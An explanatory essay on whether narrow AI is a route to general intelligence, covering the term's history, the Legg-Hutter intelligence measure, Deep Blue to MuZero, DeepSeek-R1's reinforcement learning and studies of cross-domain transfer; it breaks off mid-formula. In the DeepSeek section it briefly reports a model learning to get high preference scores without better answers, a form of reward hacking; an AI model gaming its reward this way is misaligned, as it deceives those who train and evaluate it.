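# Narrow AI as a route to general intelligence, and what policy should do about its pace

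## What "narrow" and "general" mean, and what is being claimed

Narrow AI is built or trained for one task or family of tasks, such as playing chess, planning a route or reading X-rays. It fails at other tasks unless its makers rebuild it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform at or above human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. For most of its history, the field of AI produced narrow systems, and AGI was a distant hope. By 2026, many of the largest AI organisations had made AGI a target for the next decade.

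People have long disagreed about how narrow AI relates to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Many see narrow AI as a stepping stone, so that every better chess engine or medical scanner brings AGI a little closer. Others think the two have little to do with each other, or that work on one takes resources from the other. This matters to governments, because one that wants AGI sooner, later, or not at all needs to know whether funding or restricting narrow AI would change when it arrives. Much of the disagreement is about words. "Stepping stone" covers at least four separate claims, and the word "general" has caused trouble since people first applied it to AI.

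### Where the terms come from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race that nobody could stop. Gubrud's AGI did not have to be conscious, but it would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and take over essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind, from running a mine to planning a battle.

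The phrase did not spread from there. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and needed a title. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that their placeholder was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel heard about Gubrud only some years afterwards. He dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates his popularising of the term to 2007.

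The same circle took the term "narrow AI" from Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil contrasted it with "strong AI", by which he meant roughly what people now call AGI. Goertzel disliked the term "strong AI". Its natural opposite was "weak AI", which seemed an unfair label for Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines that behave as if they had minds really have them. So people kept "narrow AI" but mostly dropped "strong AI". In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that the vast bulk of the field was doing narrow AI, and gave chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and theorem-proving as examples.

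Goertzel also concedes that the word "general" is too strong, because any real system, including a person, will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. Generality therefore comes in degrees, and whether a given system counts as AGI depends on where the line is drawn, which different people have done differently.

### One narrow system and one general-purpose model

AlphaGo, the program with which DeepMind mastered the board game Go in 2016, is one of the clearest examples of a narrow system. It plays Go at a superhuman level and does nothing else. In *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Rathi (2022) applies a stricter standard and counts its successor AlphaZero as narrow too, although AlphaZero also plays chess and shogi. He does so because AlphaZero learned by playing millions of games against itself, without transferring what it learned in any of the three games to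 the others. On this view, learning several skills separately does not make a system general. The Santa Fe Institute makes the same distinction in its teaching material, where a narrow system is not expected to cope with a similar but different task, whereas a general one would handle new tasks by analogy with what it already knows.

Unlike AlphaGo, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a general-purpose model, meaning one that is trained on broad data and can be put to many uses (legislators have since written their own legal definitions). The same trained model can draft a contract, find a bug and explain a poem without being rebuilt for each task, so it is not narrow. But a general-purpose model may fall short of human level at some of the tasks it can attempt, so being general-purpose is not enough to make it AGI.

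Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that some computer scientists think large language models, the text-generating systems that include GPT-5, have already reached general intelligence. Attempts to measure it suggest otherwise. A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, split general intelligence into ten cognitive domains taken from a well-tested psychological model of human ability. GPT-5, the most capable system they tested, scored 57%, according to Fortune (2026).

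That score is more than a year old, and frontier models have since improved a great deal in some areas. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists AI runs that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with machine-checkable proofs, and that moved a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks. Pennachin and Goertzel had listed theorem-proving as a narrow speciality. Yet Genewein and colleagues, who set the bar for AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, still describe current models as superhuman in many respects and "not yet general enough". The leading models are too broad to count as narrow AI but too uneven to count as general. The historian Michael Bess expected roughly this in *Plan B for Strong AI* (2020), where he predicted that without effective regulation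 a messy run of incremental improvements would gradually blur the line between narrow AI and AGI.

### A formal measure of generality

The best-known attempt to measure degrees of generality comes from Legg, who suggested the term "artificial general intelligence", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. After surveying some seventy definitions of intelligence, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then expressed that definition mathematically.

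Their setting is that of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward instead of by copying given examples. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number, the reward. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is to say "one" every time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Chess fits the same scheme, and so, with some imagination, does nearly any task. The agent's score over all of them is

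$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where

- $\pi$ is the agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action;
- $\mu$ is one environment: a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward;
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1;
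- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1;
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer;
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the sum;
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

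Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive weights would have an infinite sum. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence.

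Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because finding $K$ requires the shortest program that produces a given description. The obvious method is to run every shorter program, but some never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which. While a shorter program is still running, it might yet produce the right description, so the search may never end. The infinite number of environments is a further obstacle. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore estimated the score by sampling. They generated random programs in a language with a handful of instructions, treated each program as an environment, discarded any that ran past 1,000 steps in a turn, and averaged the agent's rewards over the rest. They didn't need to weight the environments separately, because longer programs are less likely to turn up at random.

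We can use the formula to argue about how agents rank even without calculating their scores. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and picks the best-looking action nine times out of ten. Deep Blue earns nearly all the available reward in the chess environment, but that environment has little weight because chess is complex, and Deep Blue earns almost no reward elsewhere. The crude learner ranks higher because it earns a little reward in a vast number of simple environments.

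In a toy version with ten equally weighted tasks, a specialist that scores 1.0 on one task and 0 on the other nine averages 0.1. A generalist that scores 0.4 on all ten averages 0.4, four times as much, even though the specialist does much better on its one task.

The result depends heavily on the weights. If the specialist's task carries more than 40% of the total weight, the specialist wins. In the real measure, the choice of reference computer can have the same effect. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the computer alters $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small. But $K$ is in an exponent, so a shift of ten bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Veness accept that the choice is important for limited agents, which include all real ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link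 between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for giving simpler environments more weight. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, say they do not use the score literally and mention that one could restrict it to tasks of human interest. That seems sensible, because the formula is useful for explaining what "more general" means but is a poor test of whether a particular model is AGI.

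### Four claims under one name

The toy case also shows why the stepping-stone claim needs an argument. A specialist that already scores 1.0 on its task can't score any higher, so its average will stay at 0.10 even if engineers make it faster and cheaper. If progress in narrow AI leads to AGI, it must do so by some route other than raising the narrow system's own score, and people who say that it does may mean quite different things.

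They may mean that narrow progress is **necessary** for AGI. An AGI built without drawing on narrow AI, say by copying the structure of a human brain, would refute this, and evidence that such a route is workable would weaken it. A defender can easily make the claim unfalsifiable by calling every forerunner of AGI narrow, since each will be less general than AGI. "Necessary" could also mean either that history happened to go this way or that it could not have gone any other way. The development of today's models can support only the first meaning.

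Or they may mean that narrow progress is **sufficient**, so that enough of it will produce AGI on its own. Evidence against this would be a long period in which narrow systems multiply and improve while performance on unfamiliar tasks stands still. IBM's short history of AI describes something close to this in the decades after the field's founding, with much greater progress on specific tasks than towards human-like intelligence. A defender can reply that there was not yet enough narrow progress, and unless they say how much would be enough, no track record can prove them wrong. *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, from the technology publisher O'Reilly, holds the opposing view that "a pile of narrow intelligences will never add up to a general intelligence", because generality lies in the integration of abilities and not in their number. In the toy case, ten perfect specialists and a switch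 to choose between them would average 1.0 on the ten tasks and might still score zero on an eleventh.

A more modest claim is that narrow progress **helps** but isn't necessary. AGI could come without it, but later or at greater cost. It would count against this claim if general systems arrived just as soon, and performed just as well, when their builders used nothing from narrow AI.

How to test whether narrow AI helps build general AI depends on the kind of help. Technical help goes into the general system itself, as a reused method, a skill that carries over from one domain to another (researchers call this transfer), or a component, such as a chess engine that a broader system can call on. Researchers can test for it fairly directly by building the same system with and without the contribution and comparing the two. Practical help goes to the people building the system, as research tools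 or money. A faster algorithm for multiplying matrices makes training cheaper even if the model never learns the algorithm, and profits from a medical scanner can pay for a general model that shares no code with it. Researchers can't rerun history without those profits, so they have to rely on rougher evidence from budgets and hours saved. Policy also affects the two kinds of help differently, because restricting a product cuts off its income but doesn't withdraw methods that have already been published.

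Finally, some hold that narrow AI **diverts** effort from AGI by drawing researchers, money and prestige towards commercial applications. Pennachin and Goertzel's description of the field in the 2000s fits this claim, though the field might have made no more progress on AGI had it tried. The claim would be weaker if cuts to narrow AI left general research no better staffed or funded, or if money and trained people from narrow work moved into general work. It is compatible with the necessity claim, since a field may need some narrow work and still do far too much of it. Diversion was a fair worry when AGI was a fringe interest, but the claim is harder to sustain now that the largest AI organisations have AGI as a stated target.

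## How a method built for one task becomes a general method

Narrow AI can help general AI most directly by supplying a method that works on other tasks. IBM's engineers built Deep Blue so closely around chess that hardly any of it was useful elsewhere. Later researchers could use much more of AlphaGo. In the years after its victories, DeepMind removed the parts of the program that were specific to Go, and by 2019 it had an algorithm that could learn 60 different games.

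### Deep Blue

Deep Blue lost a match to the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the 1997 rematch by 3.5 points to 2.5. It combined a search with an evaluation. The search, called alpha-beta, works through the program's possible moves, the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies and so on. It abandons a line of play as soon as it is provably worse than another. The evaluation scores the position at the end of each remaining line.

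*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, a leading chess program, scored positions in 2016, and says that Deep Blue's design was very similar. People chose the features that mattered, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, and gave each one a weight. The program added up the weighted features. If an extra pawn counts for +1.0 and an exposed king for −0.6, a position with both scores +0.4.

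IBM built Deep Blue's evaluation of chess positions into its hardware. The supercomputer had 30 nodes with 16 chess chips each, and it examined 100 to 200 million positions a second. Its designers wanted a single chip to hold every evaluation term in the chess books, plus others to cover the known weaknesses of chess computers. Murray Campbell, a team member, recalls in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that they doubled the system's size and speed for the rematch and "added a lot more knowledge about chess" to the hardware.

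A chip that scores pawn structures is useful only for chess, and IBM retired the machine within months. Chess programmers soon had no need for the hardware either. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz played the champion Vladimir Kramnik on an ordinary personal computer that searched only 8 million positions a second, according to Fandom's *Deep Blue*, a fan-written wiki page. *Search-contempt* (2025), a paper on training chess engines, notes that consumer machines eventually matched Deep Blue's level, but that programmers still had to code human chess knowledge by hand. They kept using alpha-beta search with these hand-made evaluations, and shogi programmers did the same with features of their own. But alpha-beta search was decades older than Deep Blue, so its continued use is little evidence that Deep Blue was a stepping stone.

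### AlphaGo Zero and its training loop

The first AlphaGo also relied on human knowledge. DeepMind trained its neural networks to predict expert players' moves, then improved them through self-play, in which the program plays against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that one version beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and another beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

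AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, started with only the rules of Go, without human games or hand-made rules of thumb, and at first played at random. After three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee, as Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported.

Self-play replaced the human experts. A neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and a value, which estimates how the game will end. Monte Carlo tree search then plays out many continuations from that position. At each step it favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good values so far, and that it has not yet tried often. Each move's share of the search's visits becomes its new probability. The new probabilities are usually better than the network's original ones because the search looks several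 moves ahead. The program uses them to pick moves for both sides until the game ends.

Training then pushes the network towards what the search found. Silver and colleagues give the loss function for AlphaZero, the next program in the line. The loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

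- $z$ is the actual result of the game, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and $v$ is the result that the network predicted. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, this term is $(1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.64$.
- $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the set of move probabilities from the search, and $\mathbf{p}$ is the set that the network proposed. Suppose that the search gives three moves 70%, 20% and 10%, while the network gave them 40%, 40% and 20%. The middle term is then about 0.99. It would fall to its minimum, about 0.80, if the network matched the search exactly.
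- $\theta$ stands for all the network's internal weights, and $c$ is a small constant. This term penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise accidents of particular games.

The formula contains nothing specific to Go. Each update moves the network's first guess a little closer to the search's result, so the next search starts from a better guess and can find a better result.

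### Taking out Go, and then the rules

AlphaGo Zero still used some facts about Go. A Go board can be rotated or reflected without changing the game, so DeepMind turned every training position into eight. The program assumed that every game ends in a win or a loss, and DeepMind had tuned its search settings for Go. AlphaZero allowed for draws, ignored symmetry and used the same settings for every game except the level of random noise that makes it explore, which DeepMind scaled to the usual number of legal moves. People still had to supply the rules and a way of encoding the board.

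Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero on chess, shogi and Go, then had it play 100 games of each against a leading program, with a minute per move.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (three days' training) | 60 | 0 | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but that training used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 more to train the network. *Search-contempt* puts the cost of generating such games in the millions of dollars. But during play, AlphaZero searched far less than Stockfish. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to the promising moves.

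Rathi counts AlphaZero as narrow because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, with no transfer between them. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, still describes AlphaZero's way of learning as general, though limited to three games. So the method had become more general, while each trained program remained about as narrow as Deep Blue.

AlphaZero's search also needed a perfect simulator. To look three moves ahead, a program has to compute the board position after each move. The rules of chess make that possible, but nobody has an exact rulebook for a factory or a household. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which removed this requirement by learning a model of the game from experience and using that model to search.

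MuZero has three learned parts. The first turns what the program observes into an internal summary, a set of numbers. The second takes a summary and an imagined action and predicts the next summary and any immediate reward. The third predicts move probabilities and a value from a summary, as AlphaZero's network does from a board. Training runs the model five steps ahead and compares its predictions with the actual rewards, the eventual results and the search's recommendations. The summary only has to be good enough to predict those quantities, so it doesn't need to resemble the board.

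MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. The same algorithm also learned 57 Atari video games. On a scale where a human tester scores 100%, its median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the previous best system. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games, but needed 20 billion frames of play to reach these results. Mandhane and colleagues later used MuZero to control the bit rate in video compression (cited in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, 2024).

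Tree search was already losing some of its value as the range of tasks widened, since it helped MuZero much less in the Atari games than in Go. In Go, searching with MuZero's learned model worked as well as searching with the real rules, even when both had about a hundred times more thinking time than in training. In the Atari games, performance was already good with only one simulated continuation and levelled off at around 100. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may have been less accurate for these games.

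### Reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked

Language models first learn by imitation, predicting the next piece of text in a vast body of human writing. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent "reasoning model", a model that writes out long chains of working before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) then showed how the Chinese company DeepSeek could produce such behaviour by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a computer can check.

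They started with a language model that DeepSeek had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), taken from web pages and e-books. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A simple program marked them by comparing the final result of a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running computer code against test cases. It gave further credit for setting out the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Each answer then received an "advantage", which measures how much better it did than the others in its group:

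$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Leaving the format reward aside, if four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the right answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. The changes stay gradual because the method limits the effect of any single update and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

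With this method, the experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students, without copying any worked solutions during this stage. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although it was rewarded only for the result and the format. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 75% on the 2025 examination, which came out after its training, so memorised questions can't easily explain the gains.

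The most important similarity to AlphaGo Zero is that the model produces its own attempts, a fixed rule scores them, and nobody has to show it what a good attempt looks like. But a language model can't start from random text the way AlphaGo Zero started from random play. If all 16 answers are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model can't learn from that group. Guo and colleagues found that smaller starting models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, did not improve meaningfully and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Self-play also supplies an opponent that gets stronger as the program does, whereas people had to provide DeepSeek's questions.

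Guo and colleagues also tried tree search, inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but it did not work well for text. A chess position offers a limited number of moves, while the number of possible continuations of a text grows explosively with every token. When they capped the search at each step, the model could get stuck on mediocre lines of reasoning. They also needed a second network, a value network, to judge half-finished answers, as AlphaGo had for half-finished games, and found it very hard to train a good one. The method that worked compares the answers within each group and uses neither a tree nor a value network.

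Tree search is still used with language models. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, describes its use in writing code, guiding autonomous agents and producing worked solutions for training other models. But according to *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), the few comparisons of computational efficiency suggested that tree search might be less efficient than simpler methods, such as sampling many answers and taking the most common one. Much of its computation goes into branches that never become part of the answer.

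Narrow test problems did contribute to general-purpose models, but the link from AlphaGo to today's reasoning models is less direct than it looks. DeepSeek-R1 uses AlphaGo's principle of learning from scored attempts, but its training algorithm came from other narrow projects. The algorithm is a simplified form of proximal policy optimisation, which Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017 and tested on simulated robots and Atari games.

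The available checks also limit how general the method is. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was weak at writing and open-ended questions. To make a more useful model, Guo and colleagues added human-style examples and a learned reward model, a network that scores answers according to people's preferences. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, they used those preference scores for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model learned to get high scores without giving better answers. Researchers have separately and directly measured how far training on mathematics improves performance in other subjects.

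### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have ended up far ahead of the rest, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Most researchers work as if computing power were fixed, in which case the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. But over a slightly longer time than a typical project takes, much more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it pull ahead.

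Sutton counts Deep Blue's win as an example because he sees it as a victory of massive search over attempts to exploit human understanding of chess. Campbell's account of all the chess knowledge his team put into the chips fits this view less well. Both descriptions are fair, because Deep Blue had a lot of search and a lot of built-in knowledge. Later developments support Sutton, since the strongest chess programs kept using search, while AlphaZero's learned network outperformed the hand-made evaluation.

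The lesson fits the later programs even better. Each time DeepMind replaced some human knowledge of the game with learning that could use more computation, the new program was at least as strong and worked on more games. DeepSeek-R1-Zero followed the same pattern by learning without human examples of reasoning.

But Sutton's lesson cannot be used to predict which general methods will succeed. Tree search is general and can use almost unlimited computation, yet it lost out in DeepSeek's training. A method must also improve enough with each unit of computation, and how much it improves depends on the task. Language models still rely on human knowledge, but they absorb it from trillions of tokens of text, whereas Deep Blue's engineers entered it term by term. The word "ultimately" also makes Sutton's claim hard to refute, since a defender can always say that a failed general method needs more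 time or a bigger computer.

### The first-step fallacy

The main objection to reading these histories as progress towards AGI predates every program in them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, borrowing a term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, called such a reading the first-step fallacy, the belief that AI research has been moving along a continuum that ends in human-level AI, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

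*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists this first among four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. It notes that people had hailed Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as first steps towards something much broader. Mitchell, like Dreyfus, thinks such claims overlook the obstacle of common sense, by which she means basic knowledge of space, time, objects and other people, and the ability to form abstract concepts and apply them to new situations. Deep learning systems often can't transfer what they have learned in this way. Mitchell wrote that nobody yet knew how to give machines these abilities, though she left open whether larger networks and more data would be enough.

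The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that the argument was too brief to evaluate properly. He agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited training data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with very little. MuZero's 20 billion frames illustrate this gap. But he thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, because it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Mitchell had also argued that games like chess and Go are easier for machines than they seem to people. Ngo responded that mathematics and physics might turn out to be easy for machines too.

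Another reader objected that chess and Go are finite games, whereas mathematics and physics are open-ended. Ngo's guess has held up well, at least for mathematics. The machine-written mathematics that Genewein and colleagues describe would have been hard to imagine in 2021. A proof, like a game of Go, has a definite standard of success, which probably helps.

Dreyfus and Mitchell explain Deep Blue better than their critics do. It was superhuman at chess, but its victory was no evidence that machines were getting better at anything else. They are also right about AlphaZero's trained networks, each of which could play only one of its games well. But their argument does not explain how researchers extended a method from Go to chess and then to Atari, or the line of language models from GPT-3 to GPT-5. Sutton and Ngo explain these better, though neither gives any reason to think that every narrow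 success is progress toward general intelligence.

How much people have to rebuild for a new task is a better guide to a method's generality than the size of its success. Deep Blue would need new chips, features and weights. AlphaZero would need new rules, a new encoding of the board, and retraining. DeepSeek's method needs a set of questions and a reliable way of marking the answers. That barrier is much lower but still exists, and Mitchell's objection may remain strongest where nobody can write the marking scheme, as with much of everyday common sense.

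## Whether skill in one domain carries over to others

Language models are often trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems because a computer can check the answers quickly. If this training also improves a model's performance in other subjects, such as coding or biology, then work on one narrow skill has made the model more general rather than only better at mathematics. Since 2025 several teams have measured this kind of transfer directly.

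### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, began with more than 20 downloadable models that developers had already tuned for reasoning. Each took twelve tests in three groups of four. The first group was mathematics. The second was other reasoning, with questions on coding, planning, graduate science and healthcare. The third needed little reasoning, and covered such things as following instructions and answering questions about a passage. The team then calculated a "transferability index" for each of the last two groups:

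$$\mathrm{TI}_g = \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}} \times 100, \qquad \Delta R_g = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{b \in g} \frac{R_b^{\text{model}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}$$

Here $R_b^{\text{base}}$ is the score on test $b$ before the reasoning training, $R_b^{\text{model}}$ is the score after it, and $\Delta R_g$ is the average relative gain in group $g$. If a model's mathematics scores double on average and its other reasoning scores rise by half, its index for other reasoning is 50. A negative index means the model got better at mathematics and worse at the other tasks.

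The training method made the biggest difference. All nine of the listed models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, had a negative index on the tasks that need little reasoning. Five of the six trained by reinforcement learning had a positive index.

Those models also differed in size and training data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's solutions, while the other tried the problems itself and was rewarded for each correct final answer. In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues published a rerun in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, using the same starting model and nearly the same problems. The table gives scores in per cent before and after training.

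| Test | Worked examples, Huan and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, Huan and colleagues | Worked examples, Cheng and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 → 85.0 | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.7 | 75.5 → 87.4 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 21.9 | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 18.8 | 29.4 → 35.3 |
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 → 55.9 | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 56.1 | 42.4 → 47.3 |
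| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 68.6 | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 61.8 | 54.3 → 66.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 42.3 | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 22.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 |
| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 → 2.3 | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 0.0 | 35.8 → 29.1 |

The coding results are the best evidence of transfer here. Neither reinforcement-learning run included coding problems, yet coding scores rose by 11 points in the first and 6 in the second. Training the model to imitate worked examples lowered coding scores both times.

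Huan and colleagues explain the difference by how much each method changes the model. A model that learns from its own attempts stays close to what it would have written anyway, while one that imitates another model picks up that model's patterns, including some that make sense only in mathematics. When they asked for a resignation email, reinforcement learning had noticeably changed the model's preferences for only 14 tokens of its answer, while imitation had changed them for 158, including a string of "Wait" and "Hmm". Scores of 0% and 2% on spotting false statements also look more like a formatting failure than a lack of knowledge, since random yes-or-no answers would be right about half the time.

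The index exaggerates the transfer. The reinforcement-learning model's index for other reasoning was +79.6, but nearly nine-tenths of that group's relative gain comes from the planning test, where the score rose from a very low 10.7%. Without that test, the index would be about 15. In the rerun, the same model scored 54.3% on planning before training, so the low starting score probably had more to do with how the first team ran the test than with the model's ability to plan. One reading test, CoQA, distorts the third group's index in the same way. Because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, a model can also get a high index by improving little in mathematics. A copy that imitated shorter solutions gained least in mathematics and got +741.5. The plain scores are more reliable, and they show moderate gains in coding and science.

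The rerun also weakens the claim that reinforcement learning protects a model's other abilities. The Qwen model got worse at following instructions and at using software tools, where its score fell from 30.9% to 22.7%. Cheng and colleagues then trained Google's Gemma 3 on the same problems, and its scores moved in the opposite direction on several tests. Its tool use score rose from 43.3% to 52.6%, while its planning score fell from 69.3% to 65.0%. So the effect of training on a given set of mathematics problems depends on the model.

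### Where the gains come from

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether skills carry over in both directions between domains such as mathematics and science. They trained copies of a small Qwen model on 5,000 problems each from mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, and tested every copy on all four. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

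| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic problems about knights and knaves improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems did, though it can't have taught the model algebra. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics from its original training text, and that practice at almost any kind of reasoning was enough to bring it out. The model hardly improved at logic or puzzles, which they think are rare in that text, unless it practised them specifically. The copy trained on logic reached 97.7% on the logic test, and none of the others got past 33%.

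*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the answers, improved performance in mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did. The reverse did not hold, because improvement on open-ended requests depended on having a model score the answers, and a strict right-or-wrong check soon stopped helping.

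Part of the apparent transfer also comes from models getting better at giving usable answers. The science test in the table has four options per question, so guessing should score 25%. The untrained model scored about 10%, presumably because it often failed to give a usable answer, and the copy trained on mathematics scored 19.6%, still below guessing. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) measures separately how often a model finishes an answer and how reliable its finished answers are. In a small experiment with physics problems, reinforcement learning made the model more reliable on the problems that had earned it rewards. On unseen problems, the gain came from finishing more often. The experiment found no transfer even to much easier problems that used the same physics, though it was too small to rule out a partial effect.

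Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation for both the gains and the losses. They argue that a model answers a question by picking a strategy and then carrying it out, and that reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategy it picks. When they had their Qwen model answer 240 questions 16 times each, before and after mathematics training, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On this account, performance in another subject improves if the favoured strategies suit it and gets worse if it needs a strategy that training has suppressed. *Gym-V* (2026) reports a simple case from visual games, in which practice at FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid safely, made a model worse at the number puzzle 2048.

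One way to tell whether training adds ability or only brings it out is to let the model try each problem many times. If it has a probability $p$ of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$\text{Pass@}N = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

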